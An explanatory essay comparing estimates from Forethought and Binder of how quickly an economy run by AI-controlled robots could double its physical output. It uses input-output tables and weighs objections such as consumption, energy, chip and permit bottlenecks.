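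US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Forethought prints both figures as billions, which must be a slip, because all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion. It also prints the ratio of capital to value added upside down, but neither mistake affects the two-year result.

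Forethought then shortens the doubling time from two years to one or less, mainly because it expects AI to run the factories better. If the gain from better management is only 20%, the doubling time is still about 21 months.

The second method estimates how soon a robot could earn back the cost of building it. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so it would recover a cost of $100,000 in five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker expects to pay off the factory over about ten years. If the number of factories also has to double every year, each robot has to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about one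 year because AI would do the engineering and management for almost nothing.

Forethought is less confident in this second method. It estimates a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but at the end of the appendix it expects real-world doubling times "on the order of a few years."

Both methods also leave out the equipment of the industries that sell factories electricity, ore and buildings, which isn't part of the $5.4 trillion. If power stations can't double in a year, the factories that depend on them can't either.

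### An economy that copies itself

An input-output table fills this gap by recording what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

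An economy with only two industries, machines and power, is enough to show how this works.

| | To make $100 of machines a year | To supply $100 of power a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power used up each year | $20 | none |
| Machines that must be in place | $60 | $200 |

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $60 of machines in its machine factories and $20 of power, which takes another $40 of machines in power stations. Its $100 of machines therefore makes another $100 each year. If the economy installs all of them, it has $200 of machines after one year and $400 after two.

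Output grows this fast only if 60% of new machines go to factories and 40% to power stations. If all new machines went to factories in the first year, they would have enough equipment to make $267 of machines but only enough power to make $100, so output wouldn't grow. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the rate with the best split, which here is 100% a year.

Delays and consumption slow growth. If new machines take an extra year to install, the stock grows from 100 to 200, 300, 500 and 800, and growth settles at 62% a year, so the stock doubles every 17 months. If there is no delay but people consume half the output, the stock grows by 50% a year and doubles in a little over 20 months.

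With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the inputs each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment it needs in place. The maximum growth rate is the largest g at which all the industries can grow together.

### Binder's results

Binder applied this to 2017 US government tables covering 402 industries. He assumed that robots and AI replace all human labour and that production methods otherwise stay the same. Physical output then doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consume half of the output, it doubles every 20 months.

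The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much each assumption matters. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and doubling times are in years.

| Assumption | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots cost $30,000, and computing is no longer free | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
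| Buildings take six months to become useful, and equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption affects the doubling time most. Running factories day and night also shortens it a lot, because the same equipment produces more. The cost of robots matters less, but more than Binder's article suggests. In the series, with factories running day and night, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, whereas he writes in the article that even this increase would not slow growth significantly.

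The result is not specific to the United States. Calculations that use less detailed tables and treat labour as free give a doubling time of 1.8 years for Germany and 1.0 for France, with an average of 1.3 across the countries with reliable data.

These estimates are probably too slow because they keep production methods fixed. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an economy without the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that a robot workforce doesn't need, and with cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also brings back some older production methods. American factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output, which was expensive with human workers but would suit an economy that can build robot workers quickly. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though the size of most of the gains is uncertain.

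### Starting from today's economy

An economy that already had the fastest-growing mix of industries would double every year. In that mix, construction would make up 19.5% of US output, up from 4.7% now, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Growth would be slower until those industries had expanded.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. In the model, energy output takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run day and night. This growth is much slower than Todd's figure of a billion robots a year within five years, but far faster than any industry has ever added workers.

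Converting old factories helps less than Todd's wartime comparison suggests. Even if existing buildings and equipment can be dismantled and nearly all of their value reused, energy output in the model doubles only a few months earlier. Much of the economy's physical capital is housing, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making robots, and people still need most of the rest.

The number of robots in the world grew far more slowly in the past. Forethought reports that it most recently took six years to double, and at last year's growth rate of 9%, the number of factory robots would take eight years to double again. But this is weak evidence about how fast robots could multiply, because demand was low. Robots could do little for most firms, so those firms didn't buy them, and makers could have built more if customers had wanted them.

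Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years, which shows that complicated products can spread quickly. But those industries were small enough to draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy. When most of industry has to double at once, far fewer workers and materials are available from elsewhere, which is why the first doubling of energy output is so slow in Binder's model.

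### What the estimates assume

All three estimates assume AI can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body. Binder and Forethought also assume that AI can do planning, design and management. Binder calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, but last September Figure's humanoids completed only 56% of household trials in unfamiliar homes. If physical skill lags behind office skill by a decade, the yearly doublings start a decade later.

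In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) concluded that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. In his series, he acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but argues that this is a claim about technology, not economics.

The estimates are also limited because they measure physical output rather than GDP. Machine prices collapse when machines become abundant, so a tenfold increase in machines raises the value of an economy's output by much less than tenfold. Services that only people can provide would then hold back GDP, just as scarce physical work limits the gains from cheap AI thinking. Binder deliberately doesn't forecast GDP because he is more interested in how much an economy can build, including weapons. His doubling times therefore can't be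 compared directly with a forecast of 3% or 30% economic growth.

Growth this fast also requires enough demand for the output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Beyond that, rapid growth would depend on people or governments wanting output for something much larger, such as an arms race or a project in space.

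### Binder's replies to the main objections

Binder argues that even if machines can't do everything, people freed from other work can do the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers. He expects that AI will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

Binder's reply works if the remaining share of work is small and the people freed by automation can do it. McKinsey's figures imply that physical activities no current machine can do take up about 22% of US work hours. If software did all the non-physical work, output could grow only about 4.5-fold before those activities needed more people than there are. If the remaining task is repairing chip-making machines, most former office workers couldn't do it without years of training. So the reply covers a few ordinary tasks that are hard to automate, but not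 the weak links Jones and Tonetti describe, where the missing skill is essential and rare.

His reply on minerals is stronger. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder cases, because miners have already extracted the richest ore. If the economy grew fivefold, copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne, which would hardly change the economy's growth rate. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium.

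A fourfold expansion would, however, use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would double about every year and a half at projected 2030 costs, or closer to every two years at today's. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough for reliable power. Energy also takes longer than any other industry to reproduce its own equipment, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Power seems the physical limit most likely to determine how fast the economy grows.

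Advanced chips could be another bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that chip production might be too complex to double every year however much investors spent. Binder doubted this, because chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but he said he hadn't investigated in detail and that the problem could be hidden within a larger industry in the tables. A shortage of reducers could be hidden in the same way, because a table that counts machinery in dollars can't show that one kind of gear is missing. An estimate based on such a table will be too optimistic in the early years, when suppliers of particular parts have to catch up.

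Binder says slow adoption would delay rapid growth but not prevent it. He considers a delay of a few years negligible because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether rapid growth will ever happen, but a five-year delay would matter a great deal to a firm or government planning for the 2030s.

Construction delays are less damaging than they might seem. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simplified formula:

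growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × delay)

where a is the growth rate without delays. If a is 0.8 and every piece of equipment takes five years to come into use, growth falls to 0.24, which is a doubling about every three years.

Permits can limit growth more than that formula implies. If the only obstacle is a five-year wait for approval, companies can apply in advance and spend little while they wait. But if officials approve only ten new power stations a year, the economy gets only ten more each year, however many robots are ready to build them. Growth then depends on the number of approvals and no longer compounds.

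Binder expects robots to be so profitable that some country will allow them even if others forbid them. That country would then outgrow the rest, which would put pressure on them to follow. But his calculation is for an economy that makes nearly everything it needs. A small country that allowed robots would still have to import reducers, chips and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. China, which already makes almost all the world's humanoids, could come much closer to making everything itself. So regulation in a few large manufacturing countries could slow the process more than Binder suggests, as long as they agreed to restrict robots.

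These objections are better reasons to expect slower growth than no growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues against forecasts of explosive growth, but its writer expects AI to bring much faster technological progress than most people do. If output doubled every five years instead of every year, it would still quadruple in a decade.

### Software first, then robots

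In all three accounts, better software starts the change. Robots can't multiply until AI can control them, and Forethought's first stage needs no new robots because AI raises output by directing people. That boost runs out when people are working as well as they can, but robots can keep multiplying. If the first stage raises output tenfold, a fully automated economy exceeds that gain after four doublings, which raise output 16-fold. If the first stage raises output only 3.6-fold, two doublings exceed it by raising output fourfold.

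A second identical factory with its own robots, power and materials makes as much as the first, but a second identical research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself.

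The claim that robots drive economic change is true only if "robots" means physical automation in general. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output and running data centres for 0.5%. Most of the rest is buildings, metals, machinery and energy. Robots matter because they remove the need for human workers in all those industries, including the many that use excavators and factory arms rather than humanoids.
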